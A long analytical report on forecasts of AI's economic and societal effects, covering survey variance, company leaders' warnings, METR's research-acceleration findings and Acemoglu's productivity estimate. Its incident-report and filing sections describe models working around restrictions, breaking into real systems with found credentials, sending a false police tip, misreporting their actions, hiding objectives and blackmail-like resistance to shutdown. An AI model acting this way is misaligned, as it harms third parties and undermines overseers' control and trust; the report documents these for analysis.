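Fall with slow progress: 62 − 59.2 = 2.8 points

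Difference: 7 − 2.8 = 4.2 points

4.2% of 270 million people aged 16 and over ≈ 11 million

The researchers rounded the result down to ten million because the calculation is imprecise. The slow scenario stands in for a world where AI displaces few workers, so its 2.8-point fall represents the effect of ageing and other causes. On these figures, AI accounts for 60% of the fall under rapid progress, which they describe as "roughly half".

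The estimate applies only if progress is rapid, to which economists give a 14% chance. The ten million is the difference in employment between two possible futures, not a fall from today's level. The researchers consider the estimate conservative because the population will probably grow.

"Lost jobs" is a loose description, because labour force participation includes unemployed people. When the economists' unemployment forecasts (6% with rapid progress and 5% with slow) are also taken into account, about 12 million fewer people would have jobs with rapid progress than with slow. Some of those people may not want a job. One economist wrote that AI could make people so wealthy that they prefer leisure.

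The choice of baseline matters more. Replacing the slow scenario with the CBO's projection of about 62% would make the gap around 7 points, or 19 million people. That gap probably overstates AI's effect, since economists expect a larger fall than the CBO does even when AI progress is slow. The weighting of senior economists also accounts for 3 points of the fall to 55%. Ten million is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

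### AI experts and their chief executives

The median AI expert expects unemployment of 4.8% in 2030 and 5% in 2050, or 7% and 8% if AI progresses rapidly. These forecasts are all below the 10–20% that Amodei warned about, although more than half of the experts work for AI companies.

Amodei said that AI *could* push unemployment that high, so it is fairer to compare his claim with the top of the experts' range than with the middle. The median AI expert gives a 10% chance that unemployment in 2030 will exceed 8.3%, and the same chance that it will exceed 10.8% if AI progress is rapid. So even in the rapid scenario, the median AI expert puts the chance of reaching the bottom of Amodei's range at little more than one in ten.

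The survey may have missed the company staff who expect the largest effects from AI. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took part, suggests that perhaps only the employees who saw the least impact from AI were willing to take time off work to answer. The researchers' list had 2,209 industry professionals, including some duplicates, and 30 completed the survey. LEAP ran a shorter version with 126 AI experts in February 2026, and their growth forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress were somewhat higher (6% instead of 5.3%). Because LEAP recruited its experts differently, the small difference makes it less likely that the original sample was very unrepresentative, but busy people who expect rapid change could have declined both invitations.

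Karger and colleagues conclude that the groups differ less from each other than their members do among themselves. This is clearly true for participation. With rapid progress, the medians for 2050 are a percentage point apart, while the middle half of the economists ranges from 50% to 60% and the middle half of the AI experts from 44% to 61%. It is less true for growth in the 2040s, where the groups overlap but profession does seem to matter. The middle half of the economists lies between 3.0% and 4.5%, below the AI experts' median of 5.3%, and a quarter of the AI experts forecast 10% or more.

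Economists also disagree sharply with each other. About a quarter of them expect growth of at least 5% a year to 2030 if progress is rapid. In that scenario, this group's median forecast for participation in 2050 is 46.6%, compared with 58% among the other economists. This gap of more than 11 points is much larger than any gap between the median economist and the median AI expert.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

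The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that when forecasters differ, "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, they mostly agree about how quickly a given technology spreads and how well it can replace human work, but disagree about how capable AI will become. This would explain how Acemoglu can forecast tiny gains while other economists describe explosive growth.

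Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, which measures how widely they spread around their average. They first turned each person's answers into a complete probability distribution. For growth, they fitted one bell curve to the person's unconditional range and another to the range for rapid progress. From these curves and the person's probability of rapid progress, they calculated the person's implied forecast for slow or moderate progress, combined as one scenario.

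They then pooled everyone's distributions. This is like drawing a scenario at random using the group's probabilities, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's distribution. Forecasters who gave the scenario a higher probability are more likely to be drawn. The variance of the growth rates drawn this way reflects all the uncertainty and disagreement in the group.

The researchers divided this variance into a part within scenarios and a part between them, and then divided each part again into variance within and between forecasters. If Y is growth, R the scenario and I the forecaster, the formula is:

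Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

Here E means an average, Var a variance, and the vertical bar "given". In order, the terms measure:

- how unsure each forecaster is about growth within a scenario
- how much forecasters disagree about growth within a scenario
- how unsure each forecaster is about which scenario will happen
- how much forecasters disagree about the odds of the scenarios

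Take two invented forecasters, Dana and Emil, who agree about the economics. Both expect growth of 4% with rapid progress and 2% without it, with a standard deviation of 1 point either way. Dana gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Emil gives it 50%. The terms are:

Uncertainty about growth: 1² = 1

Disagreement about growth: 0

Uncertainty about the scenario: (4 − 2)² × the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 4 × 0.17 = 0.68

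Disagreement about the odds: (4 − 2)² × the variance of 0.1 and 0.5 = 4 × 0.04 = 0.16

Now suppose Dana and Emil agree on a 30% chance of rapid progress but disagree about the economics. Dana expects growth of 3% with rapid progress and 1% without it, while Emil expects 5% and 3%. Each forecast is 1 percentage point from their average in both scenarios, so disagreement about growth contributes 1² = 1. Disagreement about the odds contributes nothing, and uncertainty about the scenario contributes 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84.

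The next table turns these numbers into shares of the total and adds the study's results for economists.

| Share of total variance | Dana and Emil disagree about AI | Dana and Emil disagree about economics | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 54% | 35% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 0% | 35% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
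| Uncertainty about the scenario | 37% | 30% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the odds | 9% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in economists' growth forecasts comes from the typical economist being very unsure what growth will be, even when told how fast AI will improve. Less of it comes from disagreement between economists, and disagreement about AI's economic effects contributes more than fifty times as much variance as disagreement about the odds of rapid AI progress.

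A simpler comparison supports this result. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median chance expected growth of 2.6% a year to 2030, and the others expected 2.2%. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the group that had thought it less likely gave the slightly higher forecast, 3.5% instead of 3.3%. LEAP's February 2026 survey also supports the result. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but still forecast growth of 2.5%.

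### Why disagreement about the odds counts for so little

As the example shows, disagreement about the odds is multiplied by the square of the difference that rapid progress makes to growth. The study's figures imply that economists expect rapid progress to change growth by only about 1 point by 2030. Even if half of them had been certain of rapid progress and half certain it wouldn't happen, this disagreement would have added about 0.24 to the variance, less than the 0.36 that comes from their actual disagreement about growth within scenarios.

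So the result depends on most economists thinking that rapid AI progress would change growth fairly little, not on their having similar views about how fast AI will progress. In a group that expected rapid progress to add 10 points to growth instead of 1, the same disagreement about the odds of rapid progress would contribute a hundred times as much to the variance in growth forecasts. Cunningham could therefore be right about the dispute between AI developers who expect explosive growth and economists who don't, while Karger and colleagues are right about the people they surveyed.

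Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario also favours the study's conclusion, because it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about economics. Economists' views on that vary widely, but they expect growth to differ by only 0.6 percentage points between the two. A rough calculation suggests that separating them would move only 1 or 2 percentage points of the variance from disagreement about economics to disagreement about AI.

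### Different readings of "rapid"

Two forecasters who both assume rapid progress may still imagine AI with different capabilities. One might picture AI that barely meets the description of rapid progress, while the other pictures AI far beyond it, or excellent software alongside clumsy robots. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

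The numbers for 2030 support them. Disagreement about growth within the rapid scenario makes up 5.6% of the total variance, and disagreement within the slow and moderate scenarios makes up 10.5%. Even if different readings of "rapid" explained the entire 5.6%, the remaining 10.5% would be far larger than the 0.3% for disagreement about the odds. People could also read "slow" and "moderate" differently, but those descriptions are closer to existing technology.

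The objection is much more serious for 2050. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about the next twenty years. The blogger Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress to 2030 was moderate or rapid. In LEAP's survey, he forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy more than 250 times larger. The study's method would count this as an unusual opinion about economics because it hardly depends on the scenario, but it comes mainly from a belief about what AI will be able to do after 2030. The 39.7% share for participation in 2050 may include a lot of disagreement about AI's abilities after 2030.

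It is also hard to separate capabilities from diffusion over such long periods. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that sufficiently capable AI could run new companies that displace the old ones, so diffusion would not have to wait for existing firms to reorganise. A forecast of slow diffusion may therefore reflect doubt that AI will ever be this capable. For 2030, however, the blogger finds it plausible that most of their own disagreement with the typical respondent is about diffusion, which supports the study's conclusion for that year.

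In the survey's one direct forecast of adoption, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, assuming rapid progress. The AI experts' figures are almost the same, at 25% and 60%, so their faster growth forecasts may not come from expecting more adoption. But the work-hours measure excludes jobs that AI takes over completely, because those no longer involve human work hours.

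### Historical charts and other anchors

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Respondents made their forecasts next to a prominent chart of the statistic's past values, and Karger and colleagues say this may be one reason the AI experts' forecasts were lower than those of some people in the industry. Bayesian Investor also thinks respondents anchored on past values, and expects many of their forecasts to be too cautious by a factor of about ten.

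Economists forecast some values outside the range the US has recorded since 1980, such as labor force participation of 55% and a wealth share of 80%, but their growth forecasts stayed within it. The chart may have held growth forecasts down, but economists also know without it that advanced economies rarely grow faster than 4% for long. Starting from such base rates is sound forecasting practice only if AI resembles earlier technologies. To measure the chart's effect, researchers would have to hide it from a randomly chosen half of the respondents.

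The question about scenarios contained a less obvious anchor. Its background notes gave an expert panel's average estimates from June 2025, about 30% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. These could have drawn respondents' probabilities closer together and hidden some of their disagreement about AI. This can't overturn the result for growth to 2030, because even complete disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities would have mattered less than disagreement about growth.

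### Growth above 10%

The researchers capped growth at 10% a year when they pooled the distributions, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. The cap doesn't affect the medians, so it can't explain why the AI experts' central forecast is only 5.3%. But it does hide how far apart the most extreme respondents are, because a forecast of 32% counts the same as one of 10%.

Removing the cap could raise or lower the share of disagreement that the study attributes to economics. People who expect explosive growth in every scenario would raise it, while those who expect it only after rapid progress would widen the difference between the scenarios and make disagreement about their odds matter more. Repeating the calculation with caps of 20% and 30% would show which group is larger.

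Some respondents think GDP itself will stop making sense, and a higher cap wouldn't fix that. One economist entered 20% growth for a best case of "material utopia for all" and said the numbers become somewhat meaningless at that point. Others were unsure whether production in outer space would count towards US GDP, or whether the United States would still exist.

The rapid scenario may also be too mild to capture what the most worried or hopeful people in the industry expect. It is already ambitious for 2030, with AI that manages companies at the level of a highly competent chief executive, but it is the top category and has no upper limit. Respondents who expect AI to be far beyond human abilities by then had to choose the same scenario as those who expect it to be slightly better than the best professionals. A fourth scenario that described AI in both 2030 and 2040 would separate these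 views and test Cunningham's argument more fairly.

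## Why AI developers warn of large harm

Dario Amodei expects AI to go beyond the rapid scenario, possibly before the end of 2030. In January 2026, he wrote in a passage quoted by Axios that if exponential progress continues, it can't be more than a few years before AI is "better than humans at essentially ...".

### What company leaders have forecast

The table lists some of the leaders' public forecasts. Sam Altman made his in the blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Demis Hassabis gave his on Lex Fridman's podcast, and Mustafa Suleyman gave his in an interview with the Financial Times. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's warning of September 2026.

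| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | May 2025 | AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | one to five years |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI will "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs | one to five years |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI may be more capable than everyone | one to two years |
| Amodei | September 2026 | AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet | six to twelve months |
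| Altman (OpenAI) | June 2025 | whole classes of jobs will go away, while the world gets much richer | none stated |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | July 2025 | the chance of catastrophe is "non-zero" and probably "non-negligible" | none stated |
| Suleyman (Microsoft AI) | February 2026 | AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks | 12 to 18 months |

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, and Hassabis has declined to name one because he thinks a number would suggest more precision than anyone has.

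Amodei's language about jobs softened somewhat during 2026. Fortune (2026) noted in July that his framing had "shifted considerably over the past year". Axios summarised his 2025 forecast with the words "wipe out", while his own essay in January 2026 used "disrupt", and a job that AI disrupts may survive in another form. But he kept the 50% figure and the horizon of one to five years. Counted from January 2026, that period ends in early 2031, eight months later than the original one, and the end date would move again if he repeated the same horizon in a later year.

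His warnings about other dangers became more urgent. His warning about a swarm of agents has the shortest horizon in the table, ending in September 2027. Even then it will be hard to score, because it concerns AI's potential capabilities rather than how people will actually use them.

### The argument behind the warnings

AI developers argue that AI's abilities are growing fast and that AI is speeding up the research that improves it. They say it can replace thinking work in general, which leaves displaced workers fewer other jobs to move into. They also warn that the same abilities help attackers, and that AI may act in ways its makers did not intend and may concentrate power. In their view, competition between companies leaves society little time to adapt.

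If a harm required five such claims to be true, and each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the harm's probability would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Most of the harms require fewer. An engineered pandemic could happen even if AI never speeds up research, and mass unemployment could happen without malice or loss of control. Doubts about one claim can therefore undermine one warning without affecting another.

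### How fast abilities are growing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them tasks and rates each task by how long it took people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

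Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year:

2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

If the trend held, the best horizon would be about 270 hours in November 2027, or nearly seven working weeks.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the trend, allowing for errors in the times humans took on the tasks, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time might also change if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

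Multiplying the time horizon by the same amount doesn't always represent the same progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but not the recent growth, which is all above 30 minutes.

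A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam estimated the horizons from models' scores on a general index of capabilities. Still, the gap is large for the messy work that matters to an employer deciding whether to replace someone.

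### AI that speeds up AI research

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

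METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI, which added about another 0.7 times that pace.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

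Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings clearly support an earlier date for when AI could do all AI research, but are only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

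He reasons that better AI does more research work, which adds to total research effort and so produces still better AI. If a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 8%, that one to 6.4%, and so on, the gains shrink toward zero and add up to roughly 50%. If the 10% improvement leads to a further 12% instead, each gain exceeds the last and progress accelerates until something else limits it. In growth models with automated research, acceleration depends on a similar condition.

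A doubling in pace is not enough to determine which case applies. Davidson thinks it rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would keep AI from speeding up research at all, but the shortage could still limit the speedup later. Some of the recent gains may also come from methods that work only once developers can train larger systems.

Faster research is not a catastrophe by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

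### Replacing thinking work in general

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and displaced workers could move to tasks that the machines couldn't do. Amodei argues that AI is different because it imitates human thinking in general. By the time an accountant has retrained as a paralegal, AI may be able to do that job too.

This requires AI to improve at most kinds of thinking work at about the same time, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for rapid progress in software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models on them by trial and error. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

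METR's newer tests include some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a programmer who loses their job could, for now, still move towards work that depends on judgment. This helps experienced staff more than beginners, who usually get routine assignments that a senior colleague can check quickly. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs is therefore better supported than his claim about "essentially everything".

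### Attackers and the concentration of power

Misuse requires the fewest assumptions of the dangers in Amodei's January essay, because a model that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Ortutay reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.

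The blocked attempts are good evidence that people want to misuse the models, but poor evidence of how much damage would have followed. Companies also can't count the attempts they failed to notice. The balance between attack and defence differs by field. Software makers can release a fix within days, but nobody can make people immune to a new disease that fast.

The claim about power is harder to test. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warns in the filing for its stock market listing that AI could concentrate power and wealth "both within and between countries". A ruler who can replace soldiers, censors and tax officials with machines no longer depends on those people's cooperation. AI would first have to be reliable enough to do those jobs. So far, the argument rests more on political reasoning than on measurements.

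### What the developers' incident reports show

Developers' own reports provide the most direct evidence that AI can act in ways its developers did not intend. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

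*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information.

Anthropic describes the models' behaviour in these tests as misaligned but narrow. The models kept working on the exercise, acted alone and never tried to hide their actions, and some tried to stop. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But when its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

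OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Zeff (2026) interviewed Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI reported that the model was more capable than its predecessors but was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

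These reports show that current models sometimes exceed their instructions in ways that affect real people, that more capable models don't automatically behave better, and that a developer can take weeks to notice. But a model that cuts corners on a task is very different from one that pursues its own aims for months, coordinates with copies of itself and resists being switched off. None of the incidents came close to meeting LEAP's definition of a harm event. The number of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many millions of tasks went as intended.

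How much these incidents should change a person's estimate of the risk depends on what that person expected. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and thinks such incidents are twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their estimate should rise to about 9.5%. Someone who thought such incidents were equally likely either way, because new technology always has faults, has no reason to change their estimate.

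### Competition and the time to adapt

If AI progress becomes twice as fast, the two years it can take to pass a law will bring what would once have been four years of change. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

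AI companies might all prefer to slow down together, but a company that slows down alone loses customers while the technology advances almost as fast. Anthropic acknowledges this pressure in its filing. Mills quotes its warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

OpenAI's cancellation is a partial counterexample, since the company gave up a more capable product within weeks of its planned launch. Business customers also want models that don't exceed their instructions, so competition can reward some kinds of safety. It is less likely to reward protection against harms to everyone else, such as a pandemic. OpenAI is also still competing, since it expects its future models to be even more capable.

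### Developers and scientists who expect less harm

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build goals and guardrails into future machines.

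The argument about planning has become harder to defend for computer work, now that models complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, but it remains stronger for robots. His point about domination doesn't depend on capabilities, and nothing in Anthropic's incident reports contradicts it. But the models in those reports broke into real systems to finish an exercise, without any desire to dominate, so the lack of that desire is not enough to make AI safe. His real disagreement with the worried developers is about whether guardrails will hold.

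Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. He expects companies that become more productive to hire more people, and thinks that developing AI in the open makes it safer. His argument about hiring depends on demand, because a company whose output per worker doubles needs more staff only if its sales more than double. That has often happened in growing firms, but it can't be assumed for every kind of office work. Huang also has a commercial interest, as Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers compete to buy.

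Suleyman's forecast for white-collar tasks has a shorter horizon than Amodei's, so he isn't a sceptic on jobs. In an August 2025 essay, he worried about a different harm, AI that seems conscious. He expects many people to believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights, and he thinks companies should avoid building systems that encourage this belief.

### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that warns its product could replace half of all junior office staff is also telling employers that the product can do the work. Ortutay writes that the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point", since the company presents itself to business customers as the responsible choice. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, answers "Then stop" to people who warn about the AI they are building and selling.

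Warnings could also help large firms shape regulation. Suppose a safety law cost every developer $10 million a year. That is about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion, but it would ruin many startups. A leading company can therefore favour strict rules for selfish reasons, even if the rules are good.

The usual reply is that scientists with no product to sell give the same warning. Their agreement shows that developers didn't invent the concern to sell products, but it doesn't show that the developers' higher estimates are right. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and many of the AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey work at universities. The survey respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, while Nolan gives Amodei's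 range as 10% to 25%.

Another reply is that warnings hurt the companies that issue them. The US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. A plaintiff can quote a company's own warnings to show that it knew of a danger. Amodei has also proposed taxes that would fall on his own industry, including one aimed at AI companies' outsize profits (Fortune, 2026). So far, though, the warnings haven't kept investors away. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

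The available evidence suggests that AI companies sound more alarmed in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect if their warnings were mostly hype. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, also described colleagues as more afraid in private. These are only two cases, both from one company, and a firm can exaggerate one danger while playing down another.

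The developers' motives affect how much their claims can be trusted, but they matter less for evidence that others collected. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment except free use of the models, though Anthropic could redact what METR published.

### Anthropic's securities filing

A company that sells shares in the United States has to tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic's filing of October 26, 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Mills counts 69,800 words in those pages, compared with 15,600 in the equivalent part of Meta's filing.

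In the filing, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with great autonomy. According to Nolan, the company acknowledges that this concern exists internally too. It also discloses that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well they behave. AI models, including Anthropic's, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail in attempts to avoid shutdown. After a catastrophe, even the whole insurance industry might not cover the losses.

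Mills calls the filing "unusually candid", but Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most control problems as ordinary engineering. He also thinks recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers dangers to shareholders but has little on dangers to the public.

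Companies have a legal reason to list even remote risks, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence that the company considers a catastrophe likely. The specific disclosures, such as the break-ins during tests, deserve more weight, because a company can face penalties for misleading investors about events that have already happened.

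### The charge that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before the shares went on sale, a coalition led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also alleges that the company has quietly weakened its safety pledges, lobbied for self-serving regulation and used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

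The signatories disagree about the risk. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. Geoffrey Irving also thinks the risk of extinction is high. But the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed such fears, signed too. So did Guillaume Verdon, whom *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies as Beff Jezos, an online advocate of faster technological progress.

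People can agree that a company shouldn't gain power by presenting itself as the safe one, whether or not they think AI will probably kill everyone. Their signatures are evidence of how much they trust Anthropic, not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

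## Why many economists expect modest effects

Economists who expect modest effects start from how much of the economy's work AI is likely to change and how much money that would save, whereas company leaders mostly reason from what AI will be able to do. The best-known forecast from the economists' approach is Acemoglu's, which is that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.53% over ten years.

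### Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu treats the economy as a long list of tasks. AI can take over a task or help a worker do it faster, and either way the task costs less. Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, links these savings to the whole economy. If markets are competitive and the changes are small, a saving on one task raises total productivity by that saving times the task's share of GDP. Adding up all the tasks that AI affects gives:

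gain in TFP = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving

If bookkeeping made up 1% of GDP and AI made it 10% cheaper, TFP would rise by 0.1%.

For the share of GDP, Acemoglu combined two studies. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate over 19,000 work tasks by how much of each one AI could do. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it. After weighting occupations by their total wages, he put the exposed share at 20%. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that only 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision (software that interprets images) would be worth automating within ten years. Acemoglu applied their figure to all exposed tasks:

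0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%

The savings come from two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT made professionals 40% faster at short writing tasks, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant made customer service staff 14% faster. The average is 27%, but labour makes up only 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned:

0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%

Multiplying the two results gives the gain in TFP over ten years:

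0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66%

Acemoglu then lowered this figure to 0.53% because both experiments used tasks that suit AI. He classed about 27% of the exposed tasks as hard for AI to learn and assumed labour savings of 7% on them, half the savings for customer service.

### Why so many versions of the estimate circulate

Journalists and other economists quote several different numbers from this one paper.

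| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.71% | TFP gain over ten years in the April 2024 draft |
| 0.66% | the same gain in the published version |
| 0.53% | the published gain after allowing for hard tasks |
| about 0.05% | the 0.53% gain expressed per year |
| 0.93–1.16% | GDP gain over ten years if investment rises modestly |
| 1.4–1.56% | GDP gain over ten years if firms invest heavily |
| about 5% | share of GDP in the tasks that AI affects |

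GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity encourages firms to invest. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the GDP gain at 1.1–1.6%, which includes all of the higher range but only the top of the lower one.

Some comparisons confuse ten-year totals with yearly rates. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71% and the 18% annual growth in a scenario by Korinek. But the 0.71% is a ten-year total, so the yearly figures differ about 250-fold.

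Acemoglu's 5% has also changed meaning. In the original paper, it includes tasks where AI only helps a worker. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (2026) translated, he expects AI to be able to replace people completely in less than 5% of work over the next ten years. He has kept roughly the same number but moved the end of the period from 2034 to 2036, much as Amodei did with his forecast for entry-level jobs.

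*10年内仅5%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI cited the 5% forecast in October. That is hard to reconcile with his February forecast that AI would soon automate most white-collar tasks, unless he expects employers to use little of what AI can do.

### What a large effect would require

Larger inputs show what someone who expects a bigger gain has to believe.

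| Assumption | Share of GDP affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's baseline | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Baseline plus a programming experiment with larger savings | 4.6% | 19.3% | 0.89% |
| AI is worth using for every exposed task | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| The same, with twice the saving | 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% |
| A large effect | 25% | 40% | 10% |

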